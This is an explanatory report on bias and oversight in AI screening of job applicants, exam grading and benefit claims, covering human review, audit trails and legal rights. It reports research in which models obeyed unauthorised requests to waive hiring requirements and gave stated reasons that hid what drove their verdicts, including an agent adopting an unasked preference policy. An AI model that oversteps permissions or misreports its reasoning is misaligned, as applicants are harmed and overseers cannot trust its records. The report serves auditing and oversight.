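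The larger models seemed to respond mainly to poverty. They strongly favoured people from low-income countries, but showed little or no preference for the South when the two countries had equal incomes. Some professors might endorse that policy, but a professor who had only asked an agent to handle the inbox would not know the agent had adopted one. Claude declined to choose in about 3% of cases, usually on the grounds that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory.

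Academic status also affected the models' choices. When choosing among an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a tenured professor, most models favoured the PhD candidate. GPT-4o did so in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions.

A professor could send the same article to both people, but an agent that drafts five replies before its user's next meeting has to leave other messages waiting. People can be biased too. AlDahoul and colleagues cite a field experiment in which academics were less likely to send a paywalled article to requesters with Nigerian or Pakistani names than to those with German names. When tested on one request at a time, the models treated requesters more evenly than those academics had.

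Alexander and colleagues looked for bias across a much wider range of tasks. They took activities from a national survey of how Americans spend their time and had GPT-5.4 turn them into choices between two reasonable actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. For each group, the model played 20 different people. They found 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly, covering all 17 areas of daily life in the survey. The count does not show how common such bias is, because they deliberately searched for it and rewrote scenarios that at first showed no gap.

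Some of the differences recurred across unrelated tasks. In 20 cases with a choice between formal and informal channels, the Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal one 40% of the time, compared with 57% for the White, Black and Asian characters. An agent that assumed its user preferred informal channels might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, or speak to a police officer without opening a case number. Each choice seems harmless, but together they leave the user with fewer records for a later refund, complaint or appeal. The effect could be weaker in practice, because the experiment told the model which group each person belonged to and a real agent would often have to infer it.

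The researchers also asked 500 American adults which of the 306 cases most deserved a review for bias. Participants shown the same pair of cases picked the same one only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Their written explanations suggest that some bias escapes notice partly because people tended to dismiss differences that matched their expectations. In one case, the female characters were more likely than the male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem fearful, while another thought it "definitely fits".

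## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Organisations often answer worries about hidden errors by promising that a person checks the machine's work. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. In the survey that HR Dive reported, only 26% required human oversight for every rejection. Both could be true if many companies usually review rejections but don't require it.

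The number of mistakes a reviewer can catch also depends on which decisions she reads. Suppose a screener handles 2,000 applications and gets 100 of them wrong. A recruiter who has to approve every decision could catch all 100 errors, but only if she reads all 2,000 applications. If she reads a random 200, she will come across about 10 errors and leave the other 90 in place, but she will learn that the error rate is about 5%, give or take 3 points. If she reads only the 200 that the system flags as doubtful, as New Jersey and Texas do with unusual test answers, she could find all 100 errors or none, depending on how well the flags match the errors.

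The fourth form is blind scoring, in which the reviewer judges the case before seeing the machine's score. DWP's caseworkers check requests for benefit advances this way. A blind judgment is independent of the machine's, but takes as long as doing the job without the machine.

### Screening résumés with a biased assistant

Wilson and colleagues tested what happens when the reviewer does see the machine's recommendation. They recruited Americans online, gave each of them four hiring tasks, and got usable data from 528. In each task, the participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and earlier raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth candidate's work history was in a different occupation.

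Participants did the first task without AI. In the other three, they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to be even-handed, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias copied the preference for White candidates that the researchers had measured in three real language models, or reversed it. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

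| AI recommendations | Share of AI recommendations favouring White candidates | Share of participants' choices favouring White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

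The pattern for low-paid jobs was similar. People resisted a little when the AI's bias was severe, but reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. Without AI, they showed no significant racial preference, so in this experiment the bias came from the AI.

Distrusting the AI gave participants only limited protection from its bias. Among those who called its recommendations unimportant, severe bias in line with stereotypes changed choices by only about 4 points on average, but severe bias against stereotypes changed them by 49. Hiring experience made no clear difference. Participants who took a test of their unconscious racial associations before the hiring tasks chose candidates who defied stereotypes up to 13 points more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. This result only weakly supports the bias training that many employers buy.

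The experiment's design makes human reviewers look somewhat worse than the results justify. The four real candidates were about equally good, so participants who let the AI choose between them lost nothing in quality, and nobody can identify a bias with confidence from a handful of cases. The experiment doesn't show that people would follow an AI that passed over a clearly better applicant. The participants were also not professional recruiters. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes Aylin Caliskan, the senior author, as saying that real hiring data are almost impossible to get.

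On the other hand, the researchers excluded 345 of 2,300 trials (15%) because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Some reviewers evidently miss large differences between résumés even without a misleading AI recommendation.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Reviewers can also make the opposite error and overrule a correct recommendation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both errors among members of the American public and at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The rate of following incorrect AI advice was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% at West Point. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

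Whether review helps depends on the balance between the two. If e is the share of machine judgments that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and h the share of correct judgments that reviewers spoil, then:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + h(1 − e)

If reviewers correct half of the machine's mistakes and wrongly overturn 3% of its correct judgments, they lower a 20% error rate to 12.4% but raise a 5% error rate to 5.35%. As the machine improves, reviewers have to become more careful about overruling it, though they will see fewer mistakes to learn from.

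Even a little extra effort can discourage people from correcting mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Office software can easily add such effort, for example by asking a caseworker to justify each override in writing but letting her approve a recommendation with one click.

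How reviewers are paid also affects whether they check an AI's reasoning. *Employees aren't questioning AI advice enough* (Rand, 2026) reports an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often declined to see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed that race or gender played a part. They skipped the explanation most often when their bonus depended on repayment. An agency that rewards caseworkers for closing cases quickly may give them a similar reason to skip explanations.

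The evidence from public officials is more reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. But the experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, when Dutch officials had unusually good reason to be wary of algorithms. It also measured only whether they trusted algorithms more than experts, so it could not show whether they deferred too much to both.

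### How long does a reviewer have for each case?

No More Marking estimates that a teacher needs two hours to mark 30 essays with a rubric, so 150 essays would take ten hours. If the school buys an AI grader and expects her to finish all 150 in two hours, she has 48 seconds per essay, enough to read about 190 words at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. Reading a 500-word essay once takes just over two minutes. A teacher who reads every essay before approving its score therefore needs more than five hours, and the AI can save at most half of her time.

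Recruiters may have even less time per case. A recruiter with 20 vacancies a month, 200 applicants for each and 40 hours for screening would have 36 seconds per application. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues had about a minute for each qualified candidate, which the researchers chose to match real practice. At that pace, the recruiter would need 67 hours. A reviewer keeping up with AlGhamdi's grading agent would have 45 seconds for a seven-question handwritten exam.

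Fraud flags can be easier to review because there are fewer of them. A caseworker with 25 flagged claims in a seven-hour day has about 17 minutes for each. That is enough time to read a short file, though some claims will have to wait for the claimant to find a payslip.

Requiring a reviewer to approve every case is credible only if the organisation gives up much of the time it hoped to save. Otherwise the reviewer will have to skim, and will probably rely on the machine's output to decide where to look.

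### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

One compromise is to let the machine handle clear cases and have people read the rest. Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) tried this with 342 first-year exams at the Swiss university ETH Zürich in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*. GPT-5 marked scans of the students' work against 19 rubric items, and the researchers compared its marks with the teaching assistants'.

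Without any filter, the AI's totals accounted for 85% of the variation in the assistants' totals (R² = 0.85). The average totals were close (7.89 for the AI and 7.35 for the assistants), but for a few students the AI's total was far from the assistants'. Kortemeyer and colleagues judged this good enough for practice exercises but not for an exam that counts.

They then added a filter with two tests. The first sends an item to a person whenever the AI gives less than a set amount of credit, because earlier work had found that AI graders more often deny deserved marks than award undeserved ones. The second test looks for surprises. A statistical model estimates each student's ability θ, and the difficulty b of each item and how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones (a). The expected score is:

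p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The risk of accepting the AI's score s is its distance from the expected score p, or |s − p|. For a weak student (θ = −1) and a fairly hard item (b = 0.5, a = 1.5), the expected score is about 0.10. If the AI gives full credit, the risk is 0.90 and a person looks at the work.

With strict settings, R² rose to 0.95, according to AlGhamdi's account of the study, but the filter left about 70% of the items to people, or roughly 4,500 of 6,498 marking decisions. The time saved would probably be less than 30%, since a person who checks one item usually has to read the working around it. The exam had about four items per problem, so if the filter accepted items independently, it would accept every item in only about 1% of the problems. The items left to people tend to cluster in the same problems, so the true share should be higher, though it could hardly be much above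 30%.

The 70% may also overstate the human workload. Many students skipped some of these problems because most of the marks came from multiple-choice questions, and blank pages are quick to mark. On an exam that students took more seriously, human graders might have fewer items to mark, or harder ones.

The second test can also be unfair to weaker students. If the AI wrongly gives a weak student a mark, the score looks surprising and a person may take the mark away. A strong student who makes the same mistake is more likely to keep the mark, because her expected score was higher. The expected scores also come from the AI's own marking, so an error it makes with nearly everyone won't look surprising.

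Other systems have sent less work to human reviewers. AlGhamdi cites a 2026 study in which a system for grading handwritten engineering quizzes needed manual review about 17% of the time, but its marks differed from the lecturers' by an average of about 8 points out of 100.

In a method called SURE, the model marks the same answer several times, and a person decides the score if the marks vary. This will catch cases in which the model is inconsistent, but not those in which it repeats the same mistake.

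Most mistakes seem to be ones a model repeats each time it is asked. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models decide five times whether each science answer met a rubric item. All five verdicts agreed 89.5% of the time, but the majority verdict was right only about 74% of the time. Even if every split vote had been wrong, about 60% of the errors would have come from unanimous votes. A rough estimate, based on how well the votes separated right verdicts from wrong ones, is closer to 80%.

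The number of unstable scores also depends on a setting that controls how random the model's output is. In another study that AlGhamdi cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with itself was 0.985 at the lowest setting and 0.750 at a higher one, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A school could therefore halve its reviewing by lowering the setting, without making any score more accurate.

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues got better results by asking the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10, which also takes one run instead of five. But the ratings were still a poor guide. Given one right verdict and one wrong one, choosing the one with the higher rating would identify the right one only 57% to 64% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. To keep errors among the automatically accepted verdicts to 10%, the larger models could handle only 4% to 31% of the answers, depending on the data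 set, which again leaves most of the work to people. These are not the strongest models, but Corsi and colleagues also found that the confidence ratings of three leading models did not indicate which essay marks were wrong.

### Does a review requirement excuse a bad tool?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which the evidence contradicts. The rules let an agency justify using a flawed tool that it would never allow to decide alone, on the grounds that a caseworker has the last word. The agency can then blame the caseworker when the tool fails.

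Green wants agencies to keep the caseworker, but also to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned form of oversight works, and get public approval before they start. Interviews with 22 recruiting professionals in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) lend some support to his worry. They suggest that generative AI subtly shapes how much control recruiters have over hiring decisions.

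One reply is that oversight fails because organisations set it up badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for meaningful oversight. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, practise on cases it got wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding must not hurt their careers when managers count finished cases. These conditions are sensible, but listing them does not show that reviewers who meet them catch more mistakes. The same work cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier practice, so even a review process that works at first may need to be rechecked.

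Michigan's experience suggests another reply. The state later reversed fraud findings about half as often when staff had taken part as when MiDAS had acted alone. The cases were not comparable, and the staff still made many mistakes, but it is hard to argue that claimants were better off without staff involved. Green's argument applies most strongly where an agency would not have dared to use the tool without promising review. Before relying on its reviewers, such an agency ought to show that they catch mistakes.

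AI companies require human review of some decisions in their terms of use, as some laws do. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including education, employment, credit, insurance and essential government services. For high-risk uses, the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review the output before a decision becomes final, and requires customers to disclose that they use AI. These uses include résumé screening and admissions tests but don't seem to include a teacher's ordinary marking. Anthropic also said that the requirements apply to consumer-facing uses and not to dealings between businesses, so it is not entirely clear whether they cover a ranking that only recruiters see.

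Neither policy sets a minimum reading time or requires customers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. A recruiter who approves 100 rejections in an hour might well comply with both. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no such agreement with either company.

### Review designs with evidence behind them

Blind scoring has the strongest support, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Participants in the résumé experiment showed no significant racial preference until they saw biased recommendations, so a recruiter who records her own choice first should be less exposed to the machine's bias. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether people who chose first would change their minds after seeing the AI's picks. An organisation that can't use blind scoring for everyone can use it on a random sample, which at least gives an independent estimate of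 the error rate.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of questions for checking a hiring system against European rules, includes whether more than one person reviews each case. A second reviewer who sees the same AI recommendation is likely to lean the same way as the first, so paying for a second reviewer makes more sense if at least one of the two judges the case without seeing the recommendation.

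Field evidence also suggests that recruiters can improve on a machine's list. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared three ways of finding candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal: the AI's recommendations alone, recruiters searching alone, and recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched for more candidates. The third produced the most gender-balanced results. Recruiters could choose whether to look at the recommendations, so those who did may have been more careful or had easier vacancies to fill. Still, these recruiters looked beyond the candidates they were shown, which participants in the résumé experiment could not do.

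Making the model cite its evidence can save reading time. *Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes an undergraduate research programme whose staff required the model to quote the application for every score. The staff called this the most valuable design choice for human review, because a reviewer could check the quotation instead of rereading the whole application. They compared the model's scores with human ones only informally. A reviewer who checks the quotations can quickly spot credit for a qualification that the applicant never mentioned, but still has to search the whole application for any qualification that the model overlooked.

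Reviewing only unfavourable results is another option, and it suits tools that make few mistakes when they pass someone. In a study of 252 thermodynamics exams that AlGhamdi cites, about 95% of the students whom GPT-4 marked as passing had passed, but it identified only about half of all the students who passed. A person who rechecked every fail could have found the other half, but would not have caught the roughly 5% of GPT-4's passes that were wrong.

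The evidence is weaker for having people review only the cases that the model marks as uncertain, at least if the aim is to save much work. An organisation that wants to try any of these designs can test its reviewers by planting cases where the correct judgment is already known, as scoring companies do with their human scorers. With 100 planted errors, it could estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about 10 percentage points. It should also plant correct judgments to find out how often reviewers change them to wrong ones.

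## What should an audit trail record?

Planted cases and blind samples show how often a system and its reviewers go wrong, but an applicant who thinks her rejection was a mistake needs someone to reconstruct that one decision. An audit trail is the stored record that makes this possible. Besides her application, it should include the prompt, the model version and the cut score, because a language model's decision also depends on these and any of them may have changed by the time she complains.

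### Questions a reviewer has to answer

The contents of the record follow from what a reviewer will later need to know:

| Question | What to keep |
|---|---|
| What did the system see? | The original files, and the exact text that reached the model |
| What was it working from? | The full prompt, the rubric or job requirements, the model's exact version and its settings |
| What did it do? | Every step, including files that would not open and summaries it wrote for itself |
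| What did it return? | The complete output of every run, with the finding on each requirement |
| Which cut score applied? | The number, who set it and when |
| Who approved the result? | The reviewer's name and role, what she had on her screen, and any change she made |
| What did the person learn? | The notice itself and its date |

An audit trail should include the full prompt, because small parts of it can change the outcome, as the company descriptions did in Karvonen and Marks's tests. An employer that stores only its standard template, without the text that the software inserts for each job, would lose the part that changed the outcome. If the model ranked several applicants together, or graded essays one after another in the same conversation, the audit trail should also include the other applications or essays and their order.

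*Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying the claims that AI agents make, argues that records should show each claim the system made about a candidate and the source for it. Otherwise an auditor has to reconstruct each candidate's score from logs afterwards.

The record should also keep exceptions separate from findings. A manager may waive the SQL requirement for an applicant, who then advances as if she had met it. Roy and colleagues point out that if the record merges the two, a reviewer can't tell whether the outcome came from the applicant's qualifications, a permitted exception or an error. The record also needs the name and role of whoever asked for the exception, because a model may grant an improper request and someone has to be able to find it later. In Roy and colleagues' tests, models given only the hiring rule obeyed 65% of requests by an unauthorised user to drop a mandatory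 qualification and shortlist the candidate. Telling the models what each user was allowed to do cut this to 6%, and marking the user's text as separate from the instructions cut it further, but some improper requests may still succeed.

Logs often leave out what people did with the agent's output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. An "approved by recruiter" entry looks the same whether the recruiter read the résumé or clicked through forty rejections without reading the résumés.

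### The record of one rejected application

Suppose a company rejects a software engineer and keeps the following record. The case is hypothetical.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Two-column résumé, received March 2; original file kept |
| Text sent to the model | 340 words, stored in full |
| Instructions | Prompt version 7; requirements are backend experience, REST APIs, SQL and automated testing |
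| Model | Exact version name; lowest randomness setting |
| Steps | Extracted the text, checked four requirements, gave a score; one certificate would not open, and the agent continued without it |
| Findings | SQL absent; other three present, each with the supporting line |
| Score and cut score | 61; cut score of 65, set by the hiring manager on February 20 |
| Exceptions | None |
| Review | Recruiter approved the rejection after 8 seconds without opening the résumé |
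| Notice | Email of March 5 with no reason for the rejection |

The applicant writes back that she has used SQL for three years, and a reviewer finds this in the right-hand column of her original résumé. The stored text is missing that column, so the software lost it before the text reached the model.

To find out whether the missing column changed the outcome, the reviewer should first rerun the old text several times with the same model and prompt. If it still scores about 61, the system behaves as it did in March, and she can run the corrected text. If that scores about 72, the missing column is probably why the applicant wasn't shortlisted. The first step is needed because a newer version of the model that scored everyone 11 points higher would also give 72, even if the missing column made no difference.

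The reviewer can then look for similar cases. Suppose the software dropped a column from 40 of the 900 résumés for this job, and 22 of those applicants fell below the cut score. The company can rescore all 22, although only one complained. The reviewer can also check whether the company treated comparable applicants alike. If someone with a score of 58 advanced because the hiring manager had waived a requirement, the reviewer can find that reason in the exceptions entry. The company may still have to justify the waiver.

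The finding on SQL is the most useful entry for an appeal because the applicant can answer it by pointing to a line in her résumé. A score of 61 alone would give her nothing to dispute. The record of the eight-second review is also useful because it suggests that the recruiter's approval added almost no independent evidence.

Roy and colleagues recommend keeping these components separate, but say it is still an open question whether doing so helps reviewers find and correct mistakes.

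### Why a re-run may not reproduce the decision

An employer that rents a model doesn't control how long it stays available, and a newer version may apply a different standard, as in Sunkavalli's essay study. An organisation that uses an open-weight model can keep its own copy. Without the original model, an employer can still compare the original file with the extracted text, check each finding against the résumé, and have a person judge the application without seeing the score. These checks would have been enough to find the missing column in the example above.

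Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input. Roy and colleagues ran every résumé 20 times to allow for this, although they had set the randomness to its lowest level. Suppose an applicant's re-runs average 64 with a standard deviation of 2, and the cut score is 65. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 31% of runs will pass her. A single re-run therefore can't establish whether the first result was a mistake. It is sensible to treat her as a borderline case and let a person decide. The record also has to include the original output, because a re-run can't recover it.

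The audit trail also needs to include any summaries the agents worked from, along with the original files. An agent that reads a 60-page benefit file may write itself a one-page summary, score the claim from that, and discard the summary when the task ends. If the summary left out a medical letter, the final score won't show the omission. AlGhamdi's grading agent gave its sub-agents a condensed version of the marking criteria, which could cause a similar problem if that version left out a rule.

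An audit trail may contain sensitive information, such as health information, home addresses and failed job applications, and keeping it longer allows more time for a leak or misuse. The Dutch tax authority kept dual-nationality data for years after it should have deleted it.

However, deleting every sensitive detail would make bias impossible to measure. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes letting auditors use protected characteristics such as race while withholding them from the system that scores applicants. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends a legal basis for processing sensitive personal data to organisations that use AI systems. They may process it to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

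### Treating stated reasons as claims to test

An audit trail should include the model's explanation of its verdict, but mainly as something to check. The model generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and research cited by Roy and colleagues found that such explanations need not reflect what drove the answer. Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that when changing the name on a résumé changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case from Roy and colleagues' 2026 résumé tests, an unauthorised request turned a rejection into a shortlisting, and the model's finding on the requirements also changed from unmet to met.

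A reviewer can easily check whether a reason is true of the résumé and whether it justifies the verdict under the employer's rules, but neither check shows that the reason caused the verdict. Roy and colleagues' audit has the same limit because it compares the reasons with the résumé and the permissions without examining the model's internal workings.

A better way to test whether a stated reason caused a score is to change the part of the résumé it refers to and run the model again several times. Suppose a model scores an applicant 58, below the cutoff of 65, and gives as its reason that her résumé shows no evidence of automated testing. A reviewer adds a line about testing, and the average score rises to 60. The reviewer then restores the original résumé and changes the dates to close a two-year employment gap, and the average rises to 69. The résumé did lack evidence of testing, but the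 gap, which the explanation left out, contributed much more to the rejection.

This kind of test can also mislead. If an applicant lacks two requirements and lacking either is enough for rejection, adding one won't change the verdict, even though both reasons were genuine. It helps to compare scores as well as verdicts, and to try adding both requirements at once. The reviewer also has to guess what to change and may miss the cause that mattered, so a test that finds no problem is weaker evidence than one that finds a problem.

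### Monitoring across decisions

A complete record of one decision can show that the model overlooked a qualification. It can't show how often this happens, or whether it happens more to some groups. For that, an organisation has to compare many decisions, and the common checks detect different things:

| Check | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind double scoring of a random sample | How often the system differs from a person, and how often two people differ | Rare faults |
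| Planted test cases | Whether the system and its reviewers handle known cases correctly | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Name swaps | The effect of a name when everything else stays the same | Bias that works through other cues |
| Override rate | How often reviewers change the system's result | Whether the changes were right |
| Appeal rate and success rate | Errors that people noticed and challenged | Errors in a person's favour, and those affecting people who never learned of the decision |

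The override rate is the easiest of these to collect and probably also the easiest to misread. If reviewers change 1% of results, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive. A blind sample helps distinguish these cases. If it suggests that 5% of results are wrong, the reviewers are correcting at most one error in five.

Before drawing a conclusion about one applicant from a name swap, an employer should run each version of the résumé several times and use several names from each group. In Roy and colleagues' Indian tests, surnames had no significant effect overall, but some individual pairs showed gaps, and these went in both directions. GPT-OSS gave a weakened IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Nadar is associated with groups that India's constitution protects because of caste or tribal status, so a reviewer who saw only this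 pair might conclude that the model was prejudiced. Nemotron, however, gave a legal résumé 78 under Sneha Yadav, whose surname is from the protected category, and 55 under Sneha Jha. If a gap persists after repeated runs with several names, a person should look at the case. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* advises against letting a flagged gap change the decision automatically, because a false alarm could harm the candidates the audit is supposed to protect.

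Testing the audit itself is also worthwhile. Morla and colleagues added a large artificial disparity to their data and confirmed that their benchmark detected it. Without such a test, an employer that finds no bias can't tell whether its system is fair or its audit is too weak to detect bias.

Roy and colleagues recommend a new assessment whenever the model, prompt, answer format, screening rules or permissions change. An organisation can follow this advice only if the record of each decision shows which version of each was in use.

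### Record-keeping duties in the EU and California

From December 2027, the EU AI Act's record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisation that uses it.

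Article 12 sets a detailed minimum only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It does not list the prompt, the rubric or the cut score, so the supplier of a hiring screener has to work out which events are relevant. *Record-Keeping*, appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, suggests logging each use with its accompanying details, along with identifiers for the data and the run that produced the model. These records would help an engineer trace a fault, but an applicant appealing a decision would also need the cut score and a record of the reviewer's part in it.

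Both the system's supplier and the organisation using it must keep logs. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the supplier to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for the organisation using the system, which must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an employer rents its screening system, the supplier may control the logs, so the employer should settle access to them in the contract.

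Six months is short for some of the decisions in this report. Patti Jo Cahoo received Michigan's demand for repayment almost two years after her benefits had stopped. The phrase about the system's purpose could justify keeping records longer in benefit cases, but an organisation that reads the rule narrowly might delete the evidence before a claimant knows she needs it.

California requires employers to keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). That is eight times the European minimum, and long enough for an applicant to discover a pattern that was not apparent when she was rejected. The rules took effect on October 1, 2025 (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, *California Approves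 Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, 2025).

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, focuses mainly on public statistics about groups. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

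Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the city's rules, under which the law applies if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer whose recruiters treat a ranking as one factor among several can conclude that it is exempt. But a recommendation can still shape people's choices when they are free to ignore it, as in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

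The published audits have serious gaps. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 audits, all that hundreds of hours of searching could find up to November 2024. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. It also allows test data when there is too little real data. Some auditors had used a random-number generator to invent the applicants' scores, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats people. Some employers overwrote their old audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and the reports often lacked a version number that would show whether the tool had changed.

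Missing information about applicants' race or sex affected 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference this could make. If a group has A known applicants, of whom S were selected, and x other applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between:

S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit assumes the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes it selected them all. Suppose the tool selects 45 of 100 known Black applicants and 50% of White applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. With 50 applicants of unknown race, the Black selection rate could be from 30% to 63%, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27.

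On these assumptions, 70% of the impact ratios in audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing could have fallen below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share was still 28%.

For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The resulting impact ratio can be much higher than the ratio for the employer's actual decisions. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-curve scores, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other will score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. But if the employer interviews only the top 10%, it will select about 11.7% of the first group and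 8.3% of the second, for a ratio of 0.70, which fails the rule.

Enforcement has been weak. In June 2025, the head of the city agency responsible said it had not received a significant number of complaints. She also acknowledged in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this work. Misrouted calls may be one reason there were not more complaints. When state comptroller's auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% were misrouted and never reached the agency, DLA Piper reports in its account of the December 2025 audit.

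The agency had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools.

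## What legal rights does a judged person have?

An audit trail helps a rejected applicant only if she can get someone to open it. The software engineer in the example above cannot know that a program lost a column of her résumé, or that a recruiter approved her rejection after eight seconds. Depending on where she lives, she may be able to demand notice that a machine was involved, an explanation, a review by a person, correction of wrong data, or compensation. Several of these rights apply only if a machine made the decision, which gives employers and agencies a reason to say that a person made it.

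### When does a score count as a decision?

The main European rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without any human intervention as an example. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

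The word "solely" seems to exempt any decision that a person approves. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed that exemption in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

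The German court that referred the case pointed out that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the applicant's score. The lender couldn't explain it either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision if SCHUFA's clients give it a "determining role" in granting credit, according to the court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The most important finding, quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Article 22 can therefore apply even when a bank employee makes the final decision. The ruling came more than five years after OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the German court still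 had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

The same reasoning probably applies to hiring scores, and an employer's own records would show how much its recruiters rely on them. If they reject 99% of applicants who score below 65, the score plays a determining role, whatever the company says about human review. If they shortlist a third of those applicants, it probably doesn't. The ruling sets no minimum rejection rate. An applicant can't see the employer's rate, but a regulator or court could ask for it.

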